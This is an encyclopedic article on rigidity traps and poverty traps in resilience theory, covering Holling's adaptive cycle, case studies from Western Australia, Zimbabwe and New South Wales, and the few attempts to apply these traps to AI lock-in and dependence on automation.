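# Rigidity traps and poverty traps in resilience theory, and their application to AI lock-in

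## What are rigidity traps and poverty traps?

Rigidity traps and poverty traps are two ways a system can get stuck, according to resilience theory, which grew out of ecology and now also covers economies and institutions. A system in a rigidity trap has plenty of resources, but its internal controls are so tight that nothing new can become established. A system in a poverty trap has lost so much that it cannot rebuild. Both states are harmful and can last. The ecologist C. S. Holling paired the two in *Understanding the Complexity of Economic, Ecological, and Social Systems* (2001) and again in *Panarchy* (2002), a book he edited with Lance Gunderson. Researchers have since applied them to systems such as farming regions and fisheries. A few writers have applied them to artificial intelligence, where the worry is lock-in, a state of institutions, technology or values that has become very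 hard or impossible to reverse.

Resilience theory starts from the observation that a system can have more than one stable state. Ecologists had earlier assumed a single equilibrium, to which a forest or a fish population returns after a disturbance. In 1973 Holling proposed studying how much disturbance a system can take before it tips into a different state, which he called its resilience. *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of lakes that can be either clear or turbid with frequent blooms of toxic algae. As fertilizer and manure from nearby farms load the soil with phosphorus, a lake tips more easily out of the clear state and less easily out of the turbid one. A turbid lake that resists every attempt to clean it is very resilient in this sense, which is why Walker and colleagues warn that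 resilience is not always a good thing.

### The adaptive cycle

Holling proposed the adaptive cycle in 1986 to draw attention to destruction and reorganization, which ecologists had neglected in favour of growth and maturity. The cycle has four phases, and three properties rise and fall as a system passes through them.

Potential is the stock of accumulated resources, skills and options that a system could use for change, or, loosely, its wealth. In a forest it includes the carbon and nutrients that the trees have captured, and in an economy the skills of the workforce. Connectedness is how tightly a system's internal controls are linked, and so how rigid they are. The more connected a system is, the more it governs itself and the less outside events control it. Resilience is the capacity to absorb shocks and persist.

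Allison and Hobbs (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptive Capacity, and the “Lock-in Trap”*, list the levels of potential, connectedness and resilience in each phase. For example, a forest is in the exploitation phase when a fire has cleared the ground and the first seedlings have come up. This phase is also called r, after the growth rate in the standard equation for population growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K). (N is the size of the population, and K is the largest number the habitat can support.) Fast-spreading pioneer plants race for light and nutrients. Potential is low because there is little biomass yet, and connectedness is low because the plants hardly affect one another. Resilience is high because pioneers tolerate a wide range of conditions.

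Over the following decades, slower-growing but more competitive trees take over, and the forest enters the conservation phase, or K. Carbon and nutrients build up in wood and soil, which makes potential high. Connectedness is also high, since each tree's share of light and water now depends on its neighbours. The forest looks steadier and uses its resources more efficiently, but its resilience is now low. The few specialized species that dominate cope badly with unusual conditions, and an unbroken canopy can spread a fire or an insect outbreak across the whole forest.

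When fire returns, the forest enters the release phase (Ω) and quickly loses what it took decades to store. Potential and resilience are both low, but connectedness is still high, and the tight links spread the damage. In the reorganization phase (α) that follows, the soil holds free nutrients and surviving seeds. Potential is high again, connectedness is low, and resilience is high. Few established plants are in the way, so new ones can start growing, and the forest as a whole loses little if they fail. Novelty can enter the cycle in this phase. What grows next may be much the same forest or something quite different.

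Not everyone accepts that potential jumps straight after a collapse. Fath, Dean and Katzmair (2015), in *Navigating the adaptive cycle*, object that the rise in Holling's diagram is unexplained, and they use a redrawn version in which the system falls all the way from its peak to the start of reorganization. The disagreement depends largely on whether loose nutrients and dormant seeds count as potential before anything has used them.

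Exploitation and conservation form a slow, fairly predictable front loop. Release and reorganization form an unpredictable and usually fast back loop. The sequence can vary. Walker and colleagues note that a system can move back from conservation toward exploitation, or collapse while it is still growing.

The cycle is also hard to test. Rocha, Luvuno and colleagues (2020), in a review also titled *Panarchy*, coded 42 papers using these ideas. Roughly half were conceptual or used the framework only as a metaphor. Of the 22 empirical papers, 77% used qualitative methods, and they were generally reviews of past events. The reviewers concluded that researchers still cannot tell which phase a system is in now or how likely it is to move to the next. One quantitative study they discuss identified the phases in European financial crises and in grasslands, but found no support for the claim that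 the two loops run at different speeds. Researchers had studied the traps less than the cycle. So the levels of the three properties are best treated as terms for describing cases rather than as measurements.

Adaptive cycles are also nested. A patch of trees goes through its cycle quickly, while the forest around it goes through its own slowly. Holling called the whole nested set a panarchy. The two most important links between levels are "revolt" and "remember". In a revolt, a collapse at a small, fast level spreads upward, as when a fire in one patch spreads to the entire forest. This is most likely when the larger level is in its conservation phase and has little resilience left. In remember, the larger, slower level shapes how the smaller one reorganizes, as when a burnt patch regrows from the seed of surrounding trees. Holling regarded a healthy panarchy as both creative and conserving,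 because the small cycles supply inventions and the large ones protect the system from inventions that would destabilize it. Fath and colleagues, citing the 2002 book, add that a system becomes trapped when information stops flowing upward.

### The two traps

If each property is either low or high, there are eight combinations. Allison and Hobbs point out that the adaptive cycle uses four of them. Holling and his colleagues proposed two of the other four as traps.

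In a poverty trap, all three properties are low. Misuse or an outside shock has destroyed the system's resources and the variety it would need to start again. Holling's ecological example is a productive savanna that people overuse until it flips into an eroding state with sparse vegetation. The next drought strips away more soil, but economic pressures keep sheep on the land. His social example is a society traumatized by conflict or upheaval. It has lost its cohesion and its ability to adapt, and people can depend only on themselves and perhaps their families. Low connectedness does as much harm as low wealth, since someone with a good idea has no way to recruit others to work on it. Allison and Hobbs add the collapsed fisheries for Pacific sardine and Peruvian anchoveta, though they note a debate over how much climate and fishing each contributed.

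Economists have had their own theory of poverty traps since the 1950s, which describes the feedbacks that keep people poor. Holling's term is broader and can also apply to a fishery or a grassland. A low-income community would not be in his kind of trap if its people were well organized and could recover from a bad year.

The rigidity trap is the opposite case, with all three properties high. Its potential is accumulated wealth. Its connectedness is efficient social control, which suppresses novelty or drives out the people who introduce it. Its resilience is the ability to withstand disturbance, even after the system has stopped being adaptive. The examples in Holling's article and the 2002 book include rigid caste systems, corrupt regimes in resource-rich countries, and the Soviet Union. The resource-rich regimes fit because a government that lives on oil or minerals can pay for its police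 and patronage whether or not its citizens prosper. Allison and Hobbs report another example from the book, industrial agriculture, where command-and-control management squeezed out diversity while power, politics and profit reinforced one another.

The table sets the two traps beside the phase that most resembles a rigidity trap.

| State | Potential | Connectedness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
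| Late conservation phase | High | High | Low |
| Rigidity trap | High | High | High |
| Poverty trap | Low | Low | Low |

The late conservation phase differs from the rigidity trap only in its low resilience, so great wealth and tight control are not enough to tell whether an institution is about to break or will last for generations. Similarly, the exploitation phase and the poverty trap both have low potential and low connectedness, and differ only in resilience, which is high in the exploitation phase. Bare ground with a few scattered plants may therefore be a young forest or a ruined savanna. Both distinctions depend on resilience, the property whose meaning is least settled.

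### How can an unadaptive system be resilient?

Part of the difficulty comes from Holling's own article. When he introduces the three properties, he equates resilience with adaptive capacity, the ability to adjust responses when internal demands or outside conditions change. Later he describes the rigidity trap as highly resilient, although its defining fault is that it does not adapt, so read literally, the trap has both high and low adaptive capacity. He seems to have noticed the problem, since he calls this kind of resilience "perverse". He also writes that such systems carry the seeds of their own destruction, which makes them sound like the late conservation phase.

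Three years later, Walker and colleagues, including Holling, distinguished resilience from adaptability and transformability. They defined resilience as the capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganize while keeping essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. Adaptability is the capacity of the people in a system to influence its resilience. Transformability is the capacity to create a fundamentally new system when the existing one has become untenable.

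These definitions mostly resolve the contradiction. A caste system that absorbs every challenge and stays a caste system is resilient, but not admirably so. It may even be adaptable in this narrow sense, since a secret police force that heads off dissent is competently managing the resilience of its regime. A rigidity trap most clearly lacks transformability. Walker and colleagues describe societies in an undesirable state so wide and deep that getting out becomes extremely difficult. They cite flood control and the suppression of forest fires as cases where systems became locked in and could not transform until it was too late.

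Walker and colleagues also divide resilience into components, which helps explain how a rigid system can carry the seeds of its own destruction. The components include resistance, which is how hard the system is to move, and precariousness, which is how close it is to a threshold. A system can be both highly resistant and highly precarious. Their example is human body temperature, which sits very near a lethal level but is unlikely to reach it because the body regulates it strongly. A rigid regime could likewise be close to collapse but held back by powerful controls, and it would look unshakeable until those controls failed. The Soviet Union lasted for almost seventy years and then collapsed within a few.

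The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Rocha and colleagues classify places as rigidity traps when levees, flood barriers or chemical pest control have replaced ecological resilience at great expense. A valley behind a levee withstands most floods, so the two together are resilient as long as someone pays for the upkeep, but the valley alone is less resilient than it was before. Fath and colleagues use the related term "perverse resilience" for a part whose persistence works against the larger system, and their examples include the political bloc around fossil fuels.

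### Other definitions of the traps

Some later writers depart from Holling's scheme. Fath and colleagues redefine resilience as the capacity to get through all four phases, including collapse, so by their definition no trapped system is resilient. They call a rigid organization brittle because a few key nodes hold most of the influence and it has too little diversity to reorganize itself.

They also assign one trap to each phase. The poverty trap occurs in exploitation, when a system cannot find the resources or information to start growing. The rigidity trap occurs in conservation, when an organization has refined its processes so far that it has no room for innovation. The dissolution trap is failure to survive the release phase. The vagabond trap occurs in reorganization, when a system has survived but lost too many links to draw on its memory of what worked before, and it drifts without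 direction.

This version may well be more useful than Holling's for the managers Fath and colleagues have in mind. However, it treats a wealthy, tightly connected and brittle system as simply one in its late conservation phase, which removes the distinction between the first two rows of the table. Fath and colleagues do recognize that leaders can delay a collapse by subsidizing rigid structures or by consuming what the system needs for its own future. But they treat the collapse as inevitable, and their scheme doesn't include a rigid state that persists. That inevitability is an assumption of the model, and it would be rash to treat it as a finding when the adaptive cycle has been tested so little.

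Some accounts define the traps almost entirely by connectedness. The SARAS Institute's *Rigidity or poverty traps*, an explainer from a South American centre for resilience research, describes a poverty trap as a system that lacks key actors and has very few links. It describes a rigidity trap as a highly connected system, in which a disease can spread quickly or decision-makers lack diverse perspectives. A formal model in Carpenter and Brock's *Adaptive Capacity and Traps* (2008) also centres on the contrast between tight control and loose connections.

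The most confusing variant concerns potential. A set of teaching slides, *The Adaptive Cycle / Panarchy*, lists the rigidity trap with high connectedness and high resilience but low potential, and gives the Hindu caste system as an example. Allison and Hobbs assign those same levels to a separate "lock-in trap", which they proposed for the farming region of Western Australia. The slides may be mistaken, but they define potential as potential for change, which determines the range of possible futures, and a low score for a caste system is reasonable on that definition. Holling scores the rigidity trap high on potential because he counts accumulated wealth. The Soviet Union of the 1970s had high potential in Holling's sense, because it had heavy industry and a huge scientific workforce, but low potential in the slides' sense, because few different futures were within its reach.

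## How does a system get stuck, and what gets it out?

A bad state lasts only if something keeps it going. *Traps and sustainable development in rural areas* (Haider, Boonstra and colleagues, 2017) compared definitions of traps across disciplines and found three common characteristics: persistence, undesirability and self-reinforcement. Development economists, for example, usually describe a poverty trap as a self-reinforcing situation below some threshold of assets. A farming family that has to eat its seed grain plants less the next year, harvests less and has to eat its seed again, while a neighbour who started with a few more sacks of grain avoids this cycle.

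A lake can get stuck in its turbid state in a similar way. Carpenter (2022), in *Resilience in Social-Ecological Systems*, describes how phosphorus builds up in the sediment. Once algae have taken over, phosphorus recycles out of the sediment and keeps feeding them, so the lake can stay turbid even after farmers cut their runoff to a level the clear lake once tolerated. This is hysteresis, which means that undoing a change takes more than removing its cause. Carpenter also reports that in economic models of such lakes, the optimal policy is to pollute until the lake is just short of the threshold. But managers measure the lake imperfectly, so some will overshoot.

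### Too much control and too little

Fisheries, farms and governments can also get stuck because of how people organize them. The lake ecologist Steve Carpenter and the economist William Brock built one of the few formal models of this in *Adaptive Capacity and Traps*. The model relates the amount of control in a system to its adaptive capacity.

At one extreme, strong controls reinforce themselves and leave no flexibility. The system loses adaptive capacity, and the risk of catastrophic breakdown rises. Holling (2004), in *From Complex Regions to Complex Worlds*, describes something like this in agencies that manage natural resources. An industry comes to depend on the agency's management, the ecosystem loses resilience, and the managers become short-sighted and defensive. The agency then has few alternatives ready when a large flood or pest outbreak occurs.

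At the other extreme, in a poverty trap, connections are too loose for people to mobilize ideas and resources to solve a problem. With too little control, the system lacks the focus it needs to adapt. Ten households that each dig a shallow well may all run dry, even though together they could have paid for a deep one. In the model, outside shocks and fluctuations in internal demand produce pulses of adaptive capacity. A pulse may grow and pull the system out of the trap, or it may fade. A drought that empties all ten wells gives the households a reason to cooperate, but they may drift apart again when it rains.

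Adaptive capacity is therefore highest at some intermediate amount of control. The model fits less neatly with Holling's definitions. He gives the rigidity trap high resilience, whereas Carpenter and Brock find that excessive control makes breakdown more likely, which seems closer to the late conservation phase. Shocks can also help in their model, while in his example of a ruined savanna, the next drought only strips away more soil. Both outcomes are probably possible, because a shock can bring people together only if they still have resources to work with.

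Carpenter and Brock intended the model as a building block for more detailed models of particular regions. It shows that the verbal account of the two traps can be turned into a consistent mechanism. Finding out whether real places work this way requires looking at cases.

### The lock-in trap of Western Australia

Allison and Hobbs studied a farming region of 14 million hectares, slightly larger than England, and divided its history from 1889 to 2003 into two adaptive cycles.

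In the first, the colonial government opened land to settlers through the Homesteads Act of 1893 and the Land Act of 1898, and built railways along the valley floors. By the late 1920s farmers had cleared half the region. In the early 1930s the price of wheat fell from 23 to 8 Australian dollars a ton, the price of wool also dropped, and many farmers went bankrupt and abandoned their land. After the Second World War the remaining farmers merged farms and adopted new technology.

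The second cycle began with a boom between 1949 and 1969, when farmers cleared 364,000 hectares a year, about ten times the rate of the previous two decades, until about 90% of the region had no native vegetation left. Overproduction, wheat quotas, falling prices and drought followed in the 1970s. From 1980, governments, farmers and conservationists reorganized the institutions that manage the land, and the farmers' federation even allied with the country's main conservation group.

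Meanwhile the soil was turning salty. Deep-rooted native plants had kept the water table low, and once they were cleared it rose and carried salt toward the surface. The damage took decades to appear, but people already knew about the effects of clearing in the early 1900s. A royal commission discounted the salt problem in 1918, and the government kept releasing land it knew was susceptible. By 2000 salt affected 16% of the region, and forecasters expected that share to reach 33%. In the drier east, groundwater may take 300 years to reach a new equilibrium.

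Several feedbacks kept the region on this course. Since the 1960s the prices farmers received had fallen relative to what they paid for supplies, so they had to grow more wheat to earn the same income. This wore out the land, which then needed more fertilizer, new wheat varieties and drainage, and farmers came to depend more on the companies that sold them. Rising yields hid the decline in the land's condition. Many farms made no profit, so their owners could not afford to risk a different land use. The number of farms fell from about 23,000 in 1968 to 9,000 in 2000, and the farmers who remained were getting older.

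Policy had its own feedback, known as policy resistance, in which each new measure dealt with the side effects of an earlier one and produced more. Many tree-planting programmes meant to lower the water table failed. Protecting Toolibin Lake, a wetland of international importance, came to require pumping out groundwater beneath it, managing the streams that feed it and changing how people farmed the land around it.

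Allison and Hobbs put the region in a separate category, the "lock-in trap", where potential is low but connectedness and resilience are high. Resilience is high here because the landscape is so depleted that little can change it further. The region did not fit Holling's rigidity trap because it had used up much of its natural wealth, or his poverty trap because its farmers, suppliers and export markets were tightly connected. The term "lock-in" comes from economics, where it describes an industry with large sunk costs that may go on degrading a resource until nothing is left.

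The diagnosis is plausible, but the scoring is ambiguous. Allison and Hobbs place the region in a lock-in trap and also in the reorganization phase, which by their own table has high potential and low connectedness. They reconcile the two by changing the boundary of the system. The wheat business looks adaptive on its own, because technology and new institutions keep rescuing it, but it looks trapped once its soil, water and country towns are included. They also describe the region as highly resilient, yet vulnerable because it has lost the vegetation and dry subsoil that used to absorb heavy rain.

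Boonstra, Björkvik and colleagues (2016), in *Human responses to social-ecological traps*, object that researchers have mostly blamed traps on a lack of adaptive capacity, and they add people's desires as a cause. Desire explains much of this case, because the government wanted settlers even though it had been warned about salt. *The Historical Dynamics of Socio-ecological Traps* (2013) compares four earlier studies and concludes that a trap is a process produced by a conjunction of social and environmental events. The boom of the 1950s and 1960s was such a conjunction, combining cheap fuel, plentiful labour, good rains and a government bent on development. Without any one of these, there might be considerably more bush left.

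### How well has the theory been tested?

Testing whether systems generally go through the adaptive cycle requires evidence from more than one farming region. In *Collapse and Reorganization in Social-Ecological Systems*, Abel, Cumming and Anderies (2006) compared five collapses in dry regions of Zimbabwe and Australia. They counted an event as a collapse if the system lost so much capital that it had to rebuild or bring in help from outside. Capital included natural resources, infrastructure, money, people's skills, and the networks and rules that connect people. For each collapse, they asked what caused it, what was lost and what made recovery possible.

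The adaptive cycle predicts that systems usually collapse from the late conservation phase, after their resilience has declined. The table gives the results.

| What collapsed | In late conservation phase? | Resilience already falling? | Outside support in recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle ranching, Zimbabwe, early 1990s | Apparently | Yes | Critical |
| Wildlife ranching, Zimbabwe, from 2001 | No | No | Little, and no recovery |
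| Aboriginal society, New South Wales, 1800s | Probably not | No | None |
| Aboriginal society, New South Wales, 1930s | No evidence of it | Yes | Critical |
| Sheep farming, New South Wales, 1895–1902 | No, still growing | Yes | Critical |

Only the cattle ranches fully matched the predicted pattern. The sheep farms collapsed while the industry was still growing, when a long drought coincided with a crash in wool prices. Aboriginal society in the 1800s had been well adapted to drought for millennia and showed no sign of weakening before European diseases and settlers arrived. The evidence better supported another claim, that slowly changing conditions, such as population growth or worsening terms of trade, helped set up all five collapses, with the possible exception of the disease outbreaks.

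Zimbabwe's cattle ranchers recovered by turning to wildlife tourism after drought forced them to sell their cattle in the early 1990s. They had this alternative ready because they had been trying it out since about 1960, and a 1975 law had given landowners control of the animals on their land. Outside subsidies paid for fences, rhinoceros and elephants, and some ranches pooled their land into reserves of up to 3,500 square kilometres.

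After 2001 the government settled 300 families on wildlife ranches near the Limpopo River and gave each family 157 hectares, although a household needed about 500 to live without outside help. The game fences came down, and nobody could keep other people's cattle off the grass. The government never delivered the fencing, water and cattle dips it had promised. Drought and disease killed the livestock, poachers took the remaining wildlife, and the settlers said they were worse off than before.

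Five collapses are too few to estimate how often the theory fails. Abel and colleagues chose cases they already knew well, drew their graphs of rising and falling capital from their own reading of the history, and warned that ordinary disproof is not feasible in this kind of study. They suggest that small regions are especially exposed to outside shocks, which can interrupt a cycle at any point. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any collapse that comes at a time the theory doesn't predict can be blamed on an outside shock.

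A sceptic could say that the scheme can be made to fit any system. Every system falls into one of the eight combinations of high and low scores, phases may be skipped or run backward, and the researcher decides where the system ends and how long a phase lasts. For example, when Western Australia fitted neither trap, Allison and Hobbs named one of the unused combinations. The back loop is supposed to be faster than the front loop, but by their dates the front loop of the region's second cycle lasted 20 years, while the back loop had lasted 34 and was still going. They still counted this as an adaptive cycle and attributed the unusual timing to Kondratiev waves, long swings in the world economy whose existence some economists dispute.

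Defenders usually reply that the adaptive cycle is a heuristic, an aid to thinking that makes no predictions. Rocha and colleagues take this view of panarchy as a whole and, following the 2002 book, call it a metaphor for what might be. They also see it as a common language for people from different disciplines. A computer analysis of 2,177 abstracts gives this some support, since it found the ideas in work on cities, archaeology, business and ecosystem services, with no topic dominating. But many of the papers they read closely had no method or recognizable research question. They contrast this with the economics of poverty traps, where decades of theory and field trials have helped governments tell which interventions are likely to work.

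The reply is fair, but a heuristic cannot support a forecast that a particular institution will break or last. A manager can use it as a reminder to watch the slow variables or to plan for a collapse. Abel and colleagues found the cycle useful for recognizing how a system's behaviour changes, but they had to turn to theories of political power and investment to explain why any of their systems collapsed.

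### Getting out

Holling drew up his advice after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when he thought the world might be entering a back loop. No one can foresee the outcome at such a time, so he recommended a wide variety of experiments instead of detailed plans. The experiments had to be cheap because many would fail. He also wanted people to remove obstacles to change, preserve and share the knowledge they would need afterward, and keep everyone talking about where things were going. He thought new institutions should strengthen people's ability to cope with further change, and that the process should be given enough time. His advice rests on experience rather than on any trial, but the Zimbabwean ranchers had already done much of what he recommended. They experimented with wildlife while cattle were still profitable, and kept their managers and their knowledge of the land through the drought.

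Holling argues that the longer a system stays locked in, the more vulnerable it becomes and the bigger its eventual collapse. Democracies can avoid this by periodically evaluating and revising their arrangements. An election that removes a failing government is a small release and reorganization that can prevent a large one. In societies without such a process, a rigidity trap can end in a collapse deep enough to create a poverty trap. Holling adds that the renewal after a deep collapse usually happens somewhere else.

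Elections do not guarantee that a problem will be corrected, however. Western Australia held them throughout the decades in which farmers cleared the land. Voters can only correct a problem they see and want to fix, and the salt appeared long after the clearing that caused it.

The two traps also call for opposite treatment. A system in a rigidity trap needs looser control and more room for people who do things differently, while one in a poverty trap needs more coordination, so that a good idea can attract labour and money. Carpenter therefore advises managers to map the connections in a system before deciding whether to build or break them. Connections help a system recover after a disturbance, but they also spread the disturbance.

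In slides that draw on Carpenter and Brock, Puettmann (2017) describes a rigidity trap as a forest in which a few shade-tolerant species have locked up the nutrients. The remedy is to cut gaps where seedlings can start. In a poverty trap, disturbances come so often that the forest never gets past its early stages, and the remedies include connecting patches of habitat and reducing disturbance. The advice to reduce disturbance seems to contradict the model in which shocks help a system escape. Perhaps the difference is frequency, since an occasional shock can set off a recovery that constant shocks would interrupt.

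Money from outside needs similar care. A depleted system may be unable to restart without it, as three of the five recoveries suggest. But Abel and colleagues warn that too much support can destroy a community's ability to organize itself, and they recommend ending it once people are clearly managing on their own. For a system no longer viable, they recommend investing in whatever could replace it and withdrawing support from what keeps it going. Zimbabwe's cattle ranchers might never have switched to wildlife if the government had kept subsidizing beef. Governments find it hard to withdraw support because the people who benefit from the old arrangement usually influence the budget.

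Western Australia would need both treatments at once, since it is depleted and tightly connected. Restoring vegetation does little good if debts and falling prices push farmers to clear it again, and relieving those pressures would not remove the salt from the soil. Allison and Hobbs suggest waiting until the industry is already restructuring. As older farmers leave and their properties change hands, the government could take the worst land out of production and set some aside for native plants and animals.

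## Who has applied these traps to AI?

Hardly anyone has applied rigidity traps or poverty traps to AI. A language model imitating Holling wrote the fullest attempt to apply both. The most substantial research comes from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, a leading institute for resilience theory, but it links AI to a different kind of trap. Researchers who study AI governance through complexity science use related ideas, such as feedback loops and tipping points, but make little or no use of the traps.

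### Evolutionary traps on a global scale

In *Evolution of the polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2023) asked whether humanity as a whole could be caught in a trap. Their co-authors include Carl Folke and Garry Peterson, who both helped develop resilience theory. The paper starts from the evolutionary trap, biologists' term for a once useful behaviour that becomes harmful when conditions change. Seabirds, for example, eat floating plastic because they cannot tell it from plankton. People have a similar problem with sugar now that it is abundant.

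The authors looked for traps of this kind that span several continents. They called them Anthropocene traps, after the proposed geological era in which human activity dominates the Earth. To qualify, a phenomenon had to have grown out of something useful and have a mechanism that makes escape harder. It also had to show signs of harming human well-being worldwide, or researchers had to have hypothesized that it would.

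The work took place at the Stockholm centre between 2020 and 2022. In a questionnaire, 28 employees named 61 processes that shape the Anthropocene. After four seminars on evolution, ten of the authors proposed traps, and two half-day workshops reduced the proposals to 14. Three authors then rated each trap using data, published research and their own judgement, and the others helped settle disagreements.

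| Group | What drives the traps | Traps |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Societies organize on ever larger scales | Simplification of production, growth for its own sake, ecological overshoot, international division, contagion |
| Technology | People solve the problems caused by inventions with more inventions | Infrastructure lock-in, chemical pollution, existential technology (such as nuclear weapons), technological autonomy, disinformation and misinformation |
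| Structural | People do not notice distant or delayed effects | Short-termism, overconsumption, disconnection from nature, loss of local social ties |

In the authors' model, a trap develops in four phases, which they illustrate with antibiotics. In the first phase, initiation, scientists discover the drugs. In the second, scaling, hospitals and farms come to rely on them, and companies develop one new class of drug after another. In the third, masking, people take antibiotics for granted while resistant bacteria spread between countries, and poor monitoring delays the response. In the fourth, trapping, some bacteria resist every available drug, but modern medicine can no longer manage without antibiotics. The authors judged that 12 of the 14 traps could already be in the fourth phase.

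### The technological autonomy trap

AI belongs to the trap of technological autonomy, in which people come to rely on automation that then becomes misaligned with human needs. The authors put this trap in phase 2–3, between scaling and masking, so it was one of only two traps they thought had not yet closed. They rated it as growing because investment was rising and new forms such as generative AI and self-driving cars were appearing. They also wrote that many of AI's effects were still largely unknown and that signs of coming failures might be hidden.

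They expect permanence to close the trap. Once invented, a technology is unlikely to disappear completely, and cheap digital storage makes it even harder to get rid of. Their main example is nuclear weapons. AI models with published weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, would be another good example, because anyone can keep a copy and the developer cannot recall them.

But permanence explains only why a technology remains available, not why people would have to keep relying on it. Governments have dismantled thousands of nuclear warheads without forgetting how to build them. By contrast, an airline that no longer employs anyone who can schedule crews by hand is stuck with automated scheduling because it has lost the alternative. This is closer to the paper's concept of infrastructure lock-in, where sunk costs keep an old system going. The paper's account of technological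 autonomy would probably be stronger if it included both mechanisms.

The authors also judged how each of the 14 traps affects the other 13, which makes 182 pairs. They rated 83 of these effects as amplifying, 6 as dampening, and the rest as neutral or uncertain. (They give the total of amplifying and dampening effects as 87, although 83 and 6 make 89. The difference is too small to matter.) Technological autonomy, international division, short-termism and overconsumption each amplify eight other traps. The authors infer that dealing with a few such traps could relieve several others. This is a reasonable guess, but counting the effects doesn't measure how strong they are.

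### Why they do not call it a rigidity trap

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues explicitly distinguish their Anthropocene traps from rigidity traps and poverty traps. Researchers usually model rigidity and poverty traps as a bad state that a system settles into, while an Anthropocene trap is usually a path along which the system keeps moving. For example, in the race between new antibiotics and resistant bacteria, each new drug leads to new resistance. The race never settles, but it is hard to leave because it keeps itself going.

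They do see a parallel between rigidity traps and constraints, one of their five trapping mechanisms, in which a lack of variety prevents adaptation. They assign this mechanism to four traps, including infrastructure lock-in and the simplification of production, but not to technological autonomy.

The distinction seems right for AI as it is now. In Holling's rigidity trap, tight controls keep novelty out, whereas AI companies produce novelty constantly. A business might replace its AI model every few months and still be unable to operate without one. However, this conclusion could change if the system's boundary were drawn differently, as it did for the wheat farms of Western Australia. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues do not score their traps on potential, connectedness and resilience, so their ratings cannot be used to determine whether AI is in a rigidity trap.

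Their advice for escaping does overlap with resilience theory. They recommend monitoring and foresight, phasing out institutions that hold old arrangements in place, and keeping enough variety and spare capacity to cope with surprises. They also want better ways of handling conflict between countries. This advice is for the 14 traps in general, and little of it is specific to AI.

### How far to trust the ratings

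The ratings are the opinions of a small group at one institute. Everyone who proposed traps also co-wrote the article, and three of them did the scoring. The three outside speakers they name covered systems thinking, evolution and economics rather than AI. The authors call the assessment a first step and invite others to scrutinize it. Their criteria let a trap qualify based on a hypothesis about future harm, so a trap's inclusion in the list is not evidence that AI has trapped anyone.

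The assessment is also dated, since the workshops took place between 2020 and 2022 and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, describe the arrival in 2024 and 2025 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The scaling phase has clearly gone much further since the group met. It is harder to say whether the trap has closed, because wide use does not show that people are unable to stop. To find out, someone would have to study what happens when a hospital or a ministry tries to stop using AI.

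### Later work on AI and Anthropocene traps

*Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026), a paper written for a machine-learning conference, builds on this research. Pérez-Ortiz argues that developers should judge AI by its effects on the whole planet as well as on its users. In messy problems such as climate change, people disagree about goals and every intervention changes the system. The paper's central hypothesis is that AI built for efficiency or another narrow objective is more likely to destabilise such a system than stabilise it, unless its designers consider the wider feedbacks. Pérez-Ortiz expects such AI to reinforce Anthropocene traps and hide the growing risk, but does not analyse it as a rigidity trap or a poverty trap.

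Self-driving cars are one of the paper's examples. Automation cuts a car's operating emissions by an average of 21%, because the software drives more efficiently. But it also makes travel easier, so people may take longer trips or give up public transport. Estimates of the extra household travel range from 2% to 47%. Over the full life cycle, including manufacturing and infrastructure, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more greenhouse gas than ordinary electric ones. Testing only how efficiently the car drives would not reveal these effects.

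Pérez-Ortiz calls the hypothesis falsifiable and proposes comparing conventional AI systems with ones designed on planet-centered principles. If the planet-centered systems did no better at reducing side effects such as extra travel, the approach would fail. This is a useful test of the design principles, but it doesn't quite test the hypothesis, because planet-centered systems could do better even if conventional ones were already making things somewhat more stable.

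The Stockholm Resilience Centre's more general guide, *Resilience is critical for navigating accelerating risk*, also mentions AI. Like Walker and colleagues, it warns that harmful systems can be resilient, and it adds that powerful groups with a stake in them may resist change. It says that war, influenza and economic depression a century ago led to both welfare states and fascist regimes, and it lists AI among the present-day risks that "create conflicting forms of resilience". This is close to Holling's "perverse" resilience, but the guide names neither trap and gives no example of a harmful system that AI makes more resilient.

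### A machine-written text in Holling's name

*C.S. Holling — On AI* uses both traps by name and has a chapter on them. It belongs to the Orange Pill Cycle, a series connected with Edo Segal's book *The Orange Pill*. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it as a simulation of Holling's thinking. Holling died in 2019 and, according to an opening note, neither wrote nor endorsed the text, so it is not evidence of what he would have thought about AI.

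The text applies the poverty trap to human expertise. Companies have less reason to spend years training specialists when AI can do much of the work. Workers then move from one new tool to the next without developing the judgement to recognize a bad result. Companies come to value speed and volume, which such workers can deliver, and invest even less in training. In this account, the rigidity trap is forming around the few companies that can afford to train the most advanced models. Other organizations build their work around these companies' products, which makes switching more expensive. The technology industry as a whole is supposedly in the release phase, because AI has broken up its old division of labour.

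The training argument deserves attention whether a person or a machine wrote it. A company that trains no juniors will later have no seniors to teach new ones, a feedback like that of the farming family that eats its seed grain. But the text gives little evidence that this is happening. It relies heavily on anecdotes from Segal's book, such as one about twenty engineers in India who each began to produce as much as a whole team. Its poverty trap also lacks one of Holling's conditions, low connectedness, because the workers it describes have jobs in functioning organizations.

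The text's use of "rigidity trap" fits Holling's definition no better. It describes the AI companies' position as "profoundly brittle", which would put it in the late conservation phase, whereas Holling's rigidity trap is highly resilient. The text also states that the adaptive cycle is not a metaphor and that it can guide predictions. These claims go well beyond the evidence, as the five collapses in Zimbabwe and Australia showed.

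### Complexity research on AI governance

Kolt and colleagues treat AI as a complex system, meaning one whose overall behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. They mention neither trap, but they discuss two related ideas. They borrow from environmental governance the principle that institutions should keep adjusting their rules as they learn. They also warn that a defect in one widely used model could spread to every product built on it, which resembles a fire crossing an unbroken forest canopy.

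In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues want governance that prevents harmful tendencies from locking in. They say this lock-in could happen if governments act only after society has become too dependent on AI to change course, or if governments panic and pass rules that entrench some of AI's more dangerous aspects. They also ask how to move a system from a harmful stable pattern to a better one, which is the central question about traps. One of them, Ann Kinzig, co-wrote the 2004 article with Walker and Holling, but the paper does not use the terms "rigidity trap" or "poverty trap".

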